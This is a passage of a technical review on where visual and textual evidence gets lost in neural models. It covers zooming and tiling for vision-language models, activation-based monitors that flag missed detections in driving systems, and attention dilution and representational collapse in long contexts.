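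Waiting for the model's reply before deciding whether to tile a photo worked better on Claude. An agent that tiled a photo only after Claude said it could not tell, or stated a confidence below 70, scored within 1.4 points of an agent that tiled every photo, and used 62 to 70% as many image tokens. This is a small-scale form of deferral in which the model takes a second look instead of the case going to a person. On Gemini, the same rule scored 2.7 to 3.7 points below tiling every photo, because Gemini's replies flagged only 52 to 57% of the lost details.

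For Gemini, Vohra and Xu recommend zooming every time. In their two-step zoom, the model selects the relevant region and then receives a crop of it from the original photo. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83.0% this way, slightly higher than with tiles, while using about 40% as many image tokens.

### What a zoom adds

Zooming in can correct a model's answer even when the model already had every pixel of the photo. Claude received 304 of the 601 photos at full size, and tiling still raised accuracy on those by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet.

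Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated the possible explanations. They collected 2,753 failures of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all of which a zoom into the correct region fixed. They left the model's first view of the image unchanged and tried a series of cheaper second looks on the same region:

| Second look | What it changes | What a fix suggests |
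|---|---|---|
| Stored visual tokens of the region, repeated or on their own | No new encoding | The model had encoded the detail and not used it |
| Region cut out or surroundings masked, at the same scale | The encoder no longer processes the background with it | The background interfered |
| Pixels already received, enlarged | More tokens for the same pixels | The detail was lost or blurred in encoding |
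| Region from the original file | New pixels | The model never received the detail |

They assigned each failure to the second look that fixed it with the least compute, but only if the same operation on a random region of the same size did not fix it.

Most of the failures could be fixed without new pixels. Even when the first view had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original, enlarging the pixels the model had already received fixed 47 to 73% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Enlarging a random region fixed 1 to 3%, and using only the stored tokens fixed 4 to 19%.

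New pixels were necessary more often when the image had shrunk further. They were necessary for 23 to 50% of the failures when the image had 17 times fewer pixels, with text at the top of that range, and for 12 to 23% when it had 4 times fewer. The size of the target made little difference to how often new pixels were necessary, but on questions about objects it predicted whether enlarging the received pixels would be enough.

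Enlarging a region adds no information, but it probably helps because the encoder has to describe everything in a patch with one vector. A car a fifth of a patch wide shares that vector with the tarmac around it, and the encoder probably had little training in separating such details. Enlarging the region spreads the car over many patches. On the object benchmarks, accuracy kept improving until the region was 6 to 12 times its original size per side, which takes 36 to 144 times as many tokens. For text, it stopped improving at about 4 times. When Ge and colleagues allowed any magnification, 68 to 94% of the failures on the most heavily shrunk images could be corrected without new pixels.

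The third row of the table is the hardest to interpret. If repeating the stored tokens does not help but enlarging the pixels does, the tokens may lack the detail or may contain it in a form that the language model can't use. Ge and colleagues classify failures by how much effort the fix takes rather than by its mechanism, so their results give only an upper limit on true encoding loss.

In *InCue*, Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) also find that new pixels add little. With one Qwen model, a crop from the original photo gave only 0.5 points more accuracy than a crop from the shrunken one. But they find stored tokens more useful than Ge and colleagues do. On a set of everyday photos, copying the relevant region's tokens raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 by 12.1 points, against 2.3 points for the same number of tokens taken from the whole image. The two results may be compatible, since Ge and colleagues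 studied only failures, many of them on tiny targets. They too found that stored tokens helped more often when the target was larger or the image had shrunk less.

All of this assumes that someone knows where to zoom, and Ge and colleagues supplied the correct region. When they instead used the regions the models predicted on the most heavily shrunk images, the predicted box covered the target in only 19 to 62% of questions, and 33 to 78% of the failures had no fix.

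### Attention, background and unused evidence

In an influential earlier paper, *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) argued that models could find the right region even when they answered wrongly. They measured how much attention older models gave to the part of a photo that contained the answer, compared with other areas of the same size. In most layers, that part received more attention than average, and about as much when the answer was wrong as when it was right. Cropping the photo to that part raised the accuracy of BLIP-2, a 2023 model, from 12% to 56% on the smallest text.

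Zhang and colleagues concluded that models can find the right part of an image but cannot make out small details there. However, an above-average share of attention on a region does not mean that a model has located the detail exactly, and the boxes the models predicted were poor. The researchers also took their crops from the original image, so the experiment could not distinguish missing pixels from poor encoding or unused evidence as the cause of the errors.

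More recent experiments change the model's access to tokens it already has. *Look at Where You Think* (2026) tests a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 499 computer-generated scenes with small objects. After the model encoded the whole image, the researchers removed every visual token outside the target's box. Accuracy rose by 16.8 points, although the model had received no new visual information. A freshly encoded crop of the box raised accuracy by 27.7 points. So in these scenes, more than half of the gain from zooming came from removing distractions, and the rest required a new encoding.

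On V\*Bench, a set of real photos, removing the other tokens lowered the same model's accuracy by 9.9 points. Background can also be useful evidence. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) replaced everything around an object with plain grey. LLaVA 1.5 then identified 71% of objects correctly, up from 62%, while InternVL3.5 identified 76%, down from 91%. The object's representation changed even though its pixels stayed the same. The cosine similarity between its token vectors with and without the background averaged only 0.57 across layers in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL.

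If evidence is present but unused, increasing attention to it should correct some answers. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention to the object's region in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which their probe had found the evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. The difference supports their distinction between missing and unused evidence. But about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so either increasing attention is a crude way to make a model use the evidence, or the probe overestimates how much evidence the model can use.

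Wu and colleagues tried something similar without telling the model where to look. Their method picks a target region based on the model's current attention and how strongly each visual token affects the model's uncertainty. It then adjusts the tokens over a few steps until attention moves there. InternVL3-8B's accuracy on V\*Bench rose from 70.7% to 79.6% with no additional pixels or tokens.

Evidence can go unused in diagrams as well as photographs. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) used simple probes to read details of diagrams from the activations of small open models. In LLaVA 1.5, the probes could read every detail tested from a single vector in the vision encoder, and the information remained in the language model's visual tokens.

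### When splitting an image hurts

Tiling can lower recall if it shrinks the objects. Shi and colleagues tested resizing every drawing until its symbols are 44 pixels wide and then cutting it into tiles. This raises S from 0.40 to about 1.4 on the large drawing in the example above, but lowers it from 2.86 to 1.40 on a small drawing, where GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75. Where the symbols were already large, the method lowered recall in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data.

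Splitting an image into views provably cannot lower expected recall if every view shows the objects at least as large as they appear in the whole image, and neighbouring views overlap by at least the size of one object. Without the overlap, a simple two-by-two split cuts through 9 to 19% of the targets.

The proof assumes that more tokens per object or less content per call never hurts on average. This held in a controlled test of eight models, where 24 of the 40 comparisons significantly supported the prediction and none significantly contradicted it. It failed for some OpenAI models on very large images. In GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode, the full drawings had more tokens per symbol, but the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.33, compared with 0.89 on versions shrunk to 1,600 pixels.

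Shi and colleagues turned the conditions into a rule that keeps S at 1.5 or above, and tested it on five models and two sets of drawings. Recall rose significantly in five of the ten combinations of model and drawing set. The largest gain was for Gemini 3.8 on architectural drawings, from 0.62 to 0.90. GPT-6.1 already found 97% of the symbols in those drawings without splitting, and its recall on floor plans did not change significantly (0.63 before and 0.61 after). The rule used 3.1 to 8.6 times as many input tokens as sending the whole image, so it makes most sense where S is low and the model needs a high S.

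### Failing to see and failing to know

A sharper view of an image does not help a model that lacks the relevant fact. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) asked four open models factual questions about pictured people, landmarks, artworks, animals and plants. They checked separately whether each model recognised the subject, using one yes-or-no question with the right name and three with wrong names. If a model recognised the subject but answered the factual question wrongly, they asked that question again with the subject's name in it.

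Most failures occurred after the model had recognised what was in the image. In 51 to 64% of the questions about animals and plants, it recognised the species but answered wrongly even when the question named it. In another 13 to 21%, it answered correctly only when the question named the species, so it had learned the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture alone.

Vo and colleagues then degraded images with blur, noise, compression and shrinking until the model no longer recognised a subject it had known. They trained a probe on the visual tokens to tell these images from clear ones of subjects that the model had never recognised. The probe scored 97 out of 100 on the area under the precision-recall curve. The probability of the model's answer scored 33, close to the 31 for random guessing.

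This is weaker evidence than it looks that activations reveal degradation where confidence does not, because one group contained only damaged images and the other only clear ones. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting damage, which makes an image unusual, without detecting whether the information needed for recognition was gone. A better test would include damaged images whose subjects the model still recognised, which Vo and colleagues left out. They do warn that artificial damage may not represent natural problems such as odd viewpoints or partly hidden objects.

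The same visual tokens did little to help predict whether the model would answer correctly once it had recognised the subject. A probe on them scored 36, compared with 30 for guessing, while a probe on the last eight tokens of the prompt scored 63.

More tokens and larger models also leave many errors in place. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on images from 224 pixels wide to 8K. They fitted the error rate as a function of the language model's size N and the number of visual tokens R:

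error = e + A / N^α + B / R^β

The other symbols are constants fitted to the data, and e is the error that would remain with unlimited size and tokens. This error was near zero for most tasks that involved reading text or identifying objects, but 0.78 for reasoning about scenes in aerial images. For about 31% of the combinations of question and model series, accuracy averaged below 20% over all the sizes tested. The share was higher for reasoning questions (42%) than for perception questions (27%). Larger proprietary models may do better on these, but adding tokens is much more promising for small text in a large image than for a question that needs several steps of reasoning.

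### Losses before and inside the representation

When resizing erases the car's colour, the visual tokens may still describe the resized image perfectly well. The representation is degraded for this task because it lacks the colour needed to answer the question, but that information was lost before the network processed the image. No layer contains the colour, so a monitor that compares layers will not detect the loss.

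The activations may still encode that the car is tiny and blurred. Claude's replies suggest they do, since on more than nine in ten of the lost-detail questions it either answered that it could not tell or gave low confidence. Gemini's activations might contain the same information without it affecting the stated confidence, but checking this would require access to them.

Poor encoding changes the representation itself, so the tokens no longer distinguish a red car from a blue one even though the pixels still do. The shifts that Vilas and colleagues measured show that interference from the background can also change the representation. In principle, a monitor could look for either problem by encoding an enlarged copy of the same pixels and checking whether the answer changes, but this takes nearly as much computation as zooming.

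Information can also disappear from the vectors at one layer and return at a later one. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict where in the image each token came from. They worked well in the early layers of the vision encoder and poorly in its last layers. In the language model, their accuracy started low and rose again, peaking around layer 12 in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. The language model seems to rebuild the layout partly by detecting where each row of patches ends. Probing only the encoder's last layer would have missed this recovery.

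When a model fails to use visual evidence, the visual tokens still contain it. The evidence is lost between those tokens and the final vector, which determines the answer and its probability. A monitor that reads only the final vector may find nothing unusual, while one that reads the visual tokens could find support for a different answer. But someone would have to specify which tokens and which property to check. Veikherman and colleagues could specify both for their probe because annotators had marked the object's position and the possible answers came from a fixed list.

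## Monitors for objects a driving system fails to detect

A driving system doesn't know in advance which objects are around it. Its object detector turns each camera image or laser scan into a list of boxes, each with a class, a position and a confidence score, and the planning software works from that list. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the list has no box for the pedestrian, and so no confidence score that could be low.

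CenterPoint, a widely used detector for laser scans, lays a grid over the ground around the vehicle and computes a score for each cell and each class of object. High peaks in these scores become boxes. Suppose nine cars produce peaks of 0.9 and a pedestrian produces one of 0.04, which is too low for a box. The planner receives nine high-confidence boxes, as it would if the pedestrian were not there. A monitor inside the detector can help only if the detector's activations differ between scenes with and without the pedestrian.

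### How the evidence thins out with distance

A lidar sensor sends out laser pulses at fixed angles and records the points that reflect them. The gaps between neighbouring pulses widen with distance, so an object of width w and height h at distance d returns about

N ≈ w · h / (a · b · d²)

points, where a and b are the horizontal and vertical angles between pulses, in radians. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the points. With pulses 0.2° apart horizontally and 1° apart vertically, the back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high returns about 110 points at 20 m, 28 at 40 m and 7 at 80 m.

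Better beam placement puts more lidar beams on a car, but the number still falls with distance. Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MR-LiDAR*, studied a roadside sensor that concentrates its 80 beams near the horizon, where most road users are. They calculated that 43 beams hit a car at 20 m, 21 at 40 m and 10 at 80 m. If the sensor spread the same beams evenly, the numbers would be 14, 7 and 4.

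The driving dataset nuScenes uses a 32-beam laser sensor. *RayMamba* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that objects beyond about 40 m typically have fewer than ten laser returns. *Far3Det* (2022) reports that 15.6% of the annotated objects have none, and that about a third of those are in plain view. The standard nuScenes evaluation drops objects with no returns, so published scores usually leave them out.

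*EviScope* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports recall for a detector that combines cameras with radar, tested on recordings from trucks. The first column of figures below shows recall averaged over all objects at each distance.

| Distance | All objects | No radar returns | 1–2 returns | More than 15 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 90% | 82% | 89% | 90% |
| 25–50 m | 80% | 70% | 83% | 92% |
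| 50–100 m | 75% | 69% | 82% | 84% |
| 100–150 m | 75% | 72% | 81% | too few objects |

These figures make detection look better than it would be in a driving system, because Lyu and colleagues count an object as found if any prediction lies within 2 m of it, however low its score. A driving system would discard the lowest-scoring predictions.

Accuracy falls faster with distance when the system has no cameras. Lu and colleagues report CenterPoint's mean average precision on nuScenes, a measure that also penalises false detections. It was 72.3 within 20 m, 46.0 from 20 to 40 m and 26.7 from 40 to 50 m. In Cui and colleagues' roadside tests with a 32-beam sensor, CenterPoint's recall for cars was 87% within 20 m, 79% from 20 to 40 m and 67% from 40 to 60 m. With a 16-beam sensor, recall was 89% within 20 m but 17% from 20 to 40 m. Cui and colleagues excluded frames with fewer than 40 points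 on the target, so the true decline is probably steeper.

Objects partly hidden behind others are also harder to detect. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) reports that CenterPoint's recall was 96.2% for objects at least 80% visible and 84.1% for those less than 40% visible. The effects of distance and occlusion add up. In *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a different system placed a box within 4 m of 96% of near, fully visible objects, but only 33% of objects in the worst combination of distance and visibility.

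Much of the loss at long range happens before the network computes anything, as with the shrunken photos. *AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) used a lidar that also measures how fast each point is moving towards or away from the sensor. At 200 to 400 m, labelled objects had only about 13 to 15 points each. Even so, adding the speeds raised CenterPoint's average precision from 33 to 67 for moving cars beyond 200 m.

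### How TRIM works

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to detect CenterPoint's misses from the detector's activations. The detector's weights stay frozen, and the monitor reads activations at three places: an early block (128 channels) and a middle block (256 channels) of the backbone, which extracts features from the scan, and the neck (256 channels), which prepares those features for the final detection step.

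Each channel is a map of the scene from above, with one activation per grid cell. TRIM reduces it to five numbers: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. That gives

5 × (128 + 256 + 256) = 3,200

numbers per frame. TRIM then scales the numbers from each layer to a standard length, so that no layer dominates. As a side effect, TRIM cannot detect shrinkage that affects every activation in a layer equally.

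A small temporal convolutional network takes in the summaries of the last four frames, which span 1.5 seconds. It compresses each summary to 128 numbers, combines them over time using only present and past frames, and outputs a probability that the current frame contains a miss. It runs in 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract and summarise the activations.

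To train the monitor, Yatbaz and colleagues labeled each frame by checking only the road users in a corridor ahead of the vehicle, 50 m long and 11 m wide. A frame counts as an error if, for at least one of these road users, the detector has no prediction of the right class within 3 m with a score above 0.1. A truck reported as a bus counts as missed, and so does a car whose predicted box is 4 m off. Yatbaz and colleagues do not say whether they removed objects without any laser returns.

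The monitor was trained and tuned on 700 scenes and tested on 150 others. The test scenes contained 6,019 frames, of which 918 were errors. CenterPoint was probably trained on the same 700 scenes, since they make up the standard nuScenes training set. Its activations on those scenes may differ from its activations on new ones, which would make the monitor's task harder.

### Results on nuScenes

| Monitor | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
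|---|---|---|
| Low detector confidence | 0.436 | 0.957 |
| Distance to the nearest error-free frames | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| Early and middle blocks, one frame | 0.686 | 0.818 |
| Early and middle blocks, four frames | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| All three layers, four frames | 0.692 | 0.827 |
| Early block only, four frames | 0.661 | 0.838 |
| Middle block only, four frames | 0.694 | 0.805 |
| Neck only, four frames | 0.637 | 0.898 |

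Detector confidence did worse than chance at identifying frames with a missed object. This method takes the highest confidence in each frame and raises an alarm when it is low. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, which makes it more likely that at least one is easy to detect and gets a high score. Raising the alarm when confidence was high would have given an AUROC of 0.564.

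The nearest-neighbour score, a distance measure explained in a later section, reached 0.617 without a trained monitor, so the summaries themselves contain some information about missed objects.

Adding earlier frames raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. I would treat this gain as real but small. It held across three random seeds, and both versions were tested on the same scenes. But the version with earlier frames had scored 0.736 on the scenes used for tuning. Yatbaz and colleagues attribute this 0.032 difference, which is nearly twice the gain from adding frames, to which scenes happened to be in each set.

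The best version uses only the early and middle blocks, so it needs 1,920 numbers per frame rather than 3,200. The neck was the worst single layer, and adding it to the other two made the results worse. One possible reason is merging. Faint traces of an object may survive in the earlier layers and disappear before the neck, where the object's cells come to resemble empty road. The earlier layers also have finer spatial detail, which suits sparse scans and could also explain the result. Summaries of whole maps aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

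### What the alarms would look like

At 95% recall, the best version catches 872 of the 918 error frames. It also flags 75.9% of the 5,101 error-free frames, or about 3,870 false alarms. Of the roughly 4,740 frames it flags, 18% contain a miss, compared with 15% if it flagged frames at random.

| Error frames caught | False-alarm rate | Frames flagged | Share of flagged frames with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
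| 50% | 0.239 | 1,680 | 27% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 3,300 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 4,100 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 4,740 | 18% |

The test set covers about 50 minutes of driving, with two annotated frames per second. At 95% recall, the alarm would be on for nearly four frames in five, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would drive slowly most of the time. At 50% recall, the alarm would be on for 28% of the frames and miss half of the errors.

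The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. At 95% recall, the monitor leaves roughly 1,275 frames unflagged, and only about 46 of them (3.6%) contain a missed object, compared with 15% of all frames. This could help someone choose which recordings to skip when looking for errors, a much easier task than stopping a car in time.

The threshold is also hard to fix in advance. At a probability threshold of 0.5, the best version caught 66% of the error frames on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across seeds. An operator who retrained the monitor would have to set the threshold again, based on how serious misses and false alarms are.

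Yatbaz and colleagues accept most of this. They present TRIM as one low-compute signal among several rather than as a standalone alarm.

### LFA and camera detectors

Keser and Knoll (2026) built *LFA*, a similar monitor for camera images. It works with two detectors: Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which uses a transformer. Both have a ResNet-50 backbone with four stages. LFA averages each channel over the whole image, which gives four vectors of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, one per stage. It then maps these vectors to a common size and combines them with a small transformer into one prediction per image.

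An image counts as an error if the detector misses any labelled vehicle or person. To detect an object, it must predict a box of the right class whose overlap with the labelled box (intersection divided by union) is at least 0.5. Keser and Knoll trained the monitor on images outside the detector's training set, which avoids the problem with TRIM's training scenes. They used KITTI, which has 7,481 labelled driving images, and BDD100K, which has 100,000 driving images in more varied weather and light. The table gives the AUROC for detecting error images.

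| Dataset and detector | Monitor trained on confidence scores | Monitor trained on the last stage | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

The KITTI scores are much higher than TRIM's, but the two tasks differ in sensor, detector and definition of an error. The same method scored 0.842 on KITTI and 0.716 on BDD100K with the same type of detector, so the choice of data can matter more than the design of the monitor.

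The results in the column for confidence scores come from a monitor that Keser and Knoll trained on the detector's scores, rather than from treating a low value of a single score as a sign of trouble. On BDD100K, this monitor came within 0.02 of LFA. A monitor trained on all of CenterPoint's scores might likewise do far better than 0.436, TRIM's worst result, but Yatbaz and colleagues did not try one.

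LFA's attention weights suggest that different stages matter on different data. With Faster R-CNN, the second stage got half of the weight on KITTI, while the third got 67% on BDD100K. The first stage got almost none on either. Keser and Knoll suggest that more abstract features are more reliable when weather and light vary. A large attention weight does not prove that the monitor needs that stage, and removing layers one by one, as Yatbaz and colleagues did, tests this more directly. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, giving all four stages equal weight still reached 0.820, so most of the improvement over the last stage alone (0.793) came from having several stages.

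At the thresholds Keser and Knoll used, LFA was not always the safest choice. With DETR on KITTI, it missed 21% of the error images, while the monitor on the last stage missed 6%. They attribute this to error images being rare. But the last-stage monitor can have both an F1 score of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.891 only if most images are error images or the F1 averages over both classes. Nobody can calculate alarm counts like the ones for TRIM without knowing the actual share of error images.

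### Which object, and where?

Neither monitor identifies which object the detector missed or where it is. Both summarise activations over all positions, and their training labels apply to whole frames. The problem is worse for TRIM because its labels cover only the corridor ahead, while its summary covers the whole map. If the map reaches 50 m in every direction, the corridor makes up 5.5% of it, and traffic behind the vehicle contributes to the same five numbers as a pedestrian in front.

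Small objects barely affect such summary statistics. In a map of 10,000 cells, a pedestrian who covers four cells has almost no influence on the mean or the percentiles, and sets the maximum only if nothing else in the scene activates that channel more strongly. An alarm based on these statistics also gives the planner no location at which to brake or take a second look.

*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) describes an older method that does locate possible misses in the image, by comparing a camera detector's output across pairs of similar images. A tracker predicts each detected car's position from earlier frames, and if the detector finds nothing there, the method marks that position as a suspected miss. The same check works between the left and right images of a stereo camera. A small classifier then separates real misses from tracking errors, using features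 such as the size of the suspected box and its overlap with other detections. On KITTI with Faster R-CNN, the tracking version reached an average precision of 0.92, compared with 0.71 for flagging every suspected miss.

That score covers only the suspected misses, and a miss is suspected only if the detector found the car in an earlier frame or in the other camera. The score therefore leaves out any car the detector has never found. A monitor based on activations does not need an earlier frame or a second camera to have caught the car, which is its main advantage here.

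### Degraded representations or crowded scenes?

A frame with more objects offers more chances for a miss. If a detector misses each object independently with probability q, a frame with n objects contains at least one miss with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 0.05, a frame with one object has a 5% chance of being an error frame, and a frame with ten has a 40% chance. Suppose half of all frames have one object and half have ten. Counting the objects then detects error frames with an AUROC of 0.75, although every object is equally easy to detect and no representation is worse than any other. The numbers are invented, but this AUROC is higher than TRIM's 0.704.

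Several of the findings fit this explanation. High confidence predicted misses slightly better than chance, which makes sense if it indicates a busy road. TRIM also predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as current ones. The version with all three layers had an AUROC of 0.692 for current misses, 0.697 at half a second ahead and 0.687 at 1.5 seconds. The amount of traffic changes slowly enough to produce that pattern, although misses that last for several frames would also produce it.

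Keser and Knoll's examples of false alarms suggest the same thing. In one, LFA flagged an image in which DETR had correctly found distant vehicles that the annotators had not labelled. Keser and Knoll read this as a sign that LFA can reveal gaps in the labels. But DETR had not missed the vehicles, so LFA was more likely responding to a type of scene in which misses are common.

Crowding can't be the full explanation, because some objects are harder to detect than others. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) examined which properties predict whether five lidar detectors find a car in snow. In one of their two datasets, the number of points on the car and the car's distance together made up 40 to 50% of the measured importance, and the amount of snowfall made up less than 3%. TRIM's statistics could reflect how sparse the points are as well as how many objects there are. When points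 are sparse, evidence is lost at the sensor, not inside the network.

The same experiments show why unusual scans are a poor proxy for degraded ones. Detectors trained only in clear weather found more cars as snowfall increased. Falling snow did harm them, since filtering it out raised average precision by 6.7 points. But cars in heavier snow also had more laser points on them, probably because a coat of snow reflects laser light back more evenly than paint. A monitor that scored how unusual each scan was would probably have raised more alarms as the detectors missed fewer cars. In their review of 3D applications, Li and colleagues note that the density of laser points varies so much that it is hard to separate familiar scans from unfamiliar ones. Detectors can also easily miss objects that are ordinary in the data, such as a distant car with eight laser points in nuScenes.

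A fair test would hold the amount of traffic fixed. The simplest would compare TRIM with a count of the detected boxes, a comparison Yatbaz and colleagues do not report. A stricter test could use recordings like those of Cui and colleagues, who drove the same car along the same road with and without a parked vehicle in the way. If a monitor's score rose when the detector missed the car behind the parked vehicle, but stayed low when the detector found the car with the parked vehicle still there, crowding could not explain the difference.

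## Long contexts

A language model normally receives a long document whole if it fits the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model accepts. A clause on page 300 of a contract is therefore intact when the network starts computing, but it can still fail to influence the answer. Attention may spread too thinly over the text, different texts may end up with nearly the same final vector, or the encoding of token positions may interfere with what the model attends to.

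### How attention works

Each layer of a language model has many attention heads. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's representation. To update token i, the head multiplies that token's query by the key of each token j up to and including i, which gives a score s_ij. The same softmax function that turns logits into probabilities turns these scores into weights, a_ij, that sum to one.

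The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by a_ij. The layer adds this to the token's existing vector through a residual connection, which carries a layer's input forward unchanged.

The last token's vector in the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token. A fact elsewhere in the text affects the answer only if attention carries it into that vector, directly or through the tokens in between. The vectors of earlier tokens stay available, so they can still contain a fact that the last vector lacks.

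### Dilution

If one key belongs to the clause that answers the question and scores 10 higher than every other key, its attention weight among n tokens is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1).

| Tokens | Weight on the right key | Entropy of the weights, relative to its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.07 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 0.99 |

The entropy of the attention weights measures how evenly they are spread over the n tokens in the context, and its maximum is log n. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the attention scores stay within fixed bounds, the ratio of the entropy to this maximum approaches 1 as the context grows. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so each added token reduces the weight on all the others.

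A larger lead would compensate. Keeping half of the weight takes a lead of about ln n, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. But *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that a finite vocabulary limits the spread of the scores, and so the lead, which means attention over the whole text must eventually lose its focus as the text grows. The proof tells us little about any particular length, since a lead of 20 would still keep 99.8% of the weight among a million tokens. The example also leaves out strong distractors. If an irrelevant clause has the same score as the right one, they get equal weights, so the right one can never get more than half.

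Vasylenko and colleagues propose replacing softmax with a function called α-entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero:

a_i = max(0, (α − 1) s_i − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ is the value that makes the weights sum to one. With α = 2 and scores of 10 for the right key and 0 for the others, τ is 9. The right key then gets all the weight, whether there are a thousand other tokens or a million.

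A hard threshold can remove tokens that matter. If the positional encoding also penalises distance, tokens far enough away get no weight, however relevant they are. A fixed setting can also become too strict in long texts, because attention scores tend to spread over a wider range as tokens are added. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore let each attention head learn how to rescale its scores with length. A model trained with this method on 64-token sequences reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens on a task that involves recalling which items belong together. Most of their evidence comes from synthetic tasks and small models, so it doesn't show whether the method would help a large model.

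### When two texts get the same vector

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that long texts can produce merging. They call it representational collapse. Take a text that ends in some token, and a second text that is identical except that it repeats this token once more. Assume that all token vectors are bounded and that the influence of positional information fades to zero with distance. Then for any ε > 0, however small, the last tokens' final vectors differ by less than ε once the text is long enough:

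‖v_n − v*_(n+1)‖ < ε

The proof goes layer by layer. Both texts end in the same token, so the residual connections start from the same vector. The attention outputs can differ only because the weights on the shared tokens change slightly and the repeated token gets some weight of its own. Both effects shrink towards zero as the text grows, so the next layer receives nearly equal vectors, and the same argument applies there.

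Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two nearly equal numbers can become equal. Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over a zero followed by a row of ones and outputs the average. For 10 and 11 digits in total, the averages are 0.900 and 0.909. For 50 and 51 digits, they are 0.9800 and 0.9804. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. In this format, the first two averages remain different, but the last two both round to 0.9805. With 32-bit numbers, neighboring averages would become equal at roughly 4,000 digits.

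If two texts produce the same final vector, the model gives the same answer for both, with the same probabilities. When asked how many ones each text contains, it gives the same count for both, and at least one count is wrong. As with the red and blue cars that merged at (3, 0), nothing computed from that vector can be used to identify which count is wrong.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the digits in two strings of ones, one of them a digit longer than the other, and compared the final-layer representations. At about 50 digits, the difference was close to the smallest that the number format can represent. When they varied the digits before the end, the difference still tended to shrink, but more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart.

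It is less clear how far the theorem applies to such models, because it assumes that positional information fades with distance. Most current models encode positions by rotation, as explained below, and rotations do not fade. The assumption matters because Barbero, Banino and colleagues also give an example of two alternating patterns of scores whose attention weights stay apart at any length. The Gemma results show that merging can happen in a real model with repetitive text, but the theorem doesn't fully explain it. The theorem also doesn't cover two ordinary contracts that end in the same word and differ in one clause.

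Their best-known demonstration also falls outside the theorem. They gave Gemini 1.5 a row of ones with a zero at the end and asked for the last digit. At around 300 digits, it began to answer "one". A row ending in zero and a row of all ones have different final tokens, so the residual connection should help distinguish them. A hint that the last digit was not necessarily a 1 improved the answers considerably, which suggests that the zero was still recoverable from the text.

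Replacing softmax may help prevent merging as well as dilution. Vasylenko and colleagues compared texts that differed by one extra token. α-entmax, a sparse alternative to softmax, could keep the texts' final vectors apart up to 128,000 tokens, while under softmax the difference quickly approached zero. Their proof that sparse attention can prevent merging covers only some families of texts.

### Attention sinks

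Trained models already have a partial defence, called an attention sink, in which many attention heads give most of their weight to the first token. This token is often a marker that opens the text and has no meaning of its own. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues report a figure of about 80% for Llama 3.1 405B, in one place as the share of attention that the first token receives in a typical prompt and in another as the share of heads with a strong sink. These are different quantities, but both imply that much of the model's attention goes to a token without content.

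Attention to the first token can be useful. In one attention head in Gemma 7B, the first token's value vector is very short, so attending to it adds almost nothing to a token's representation. This head responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, which in effect switches the head off.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that sinks protect against over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors too similar. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint until only one colour is left. To test this, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the other tokens' representations when they removed the opening marker. Their theory also predicts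 stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both.

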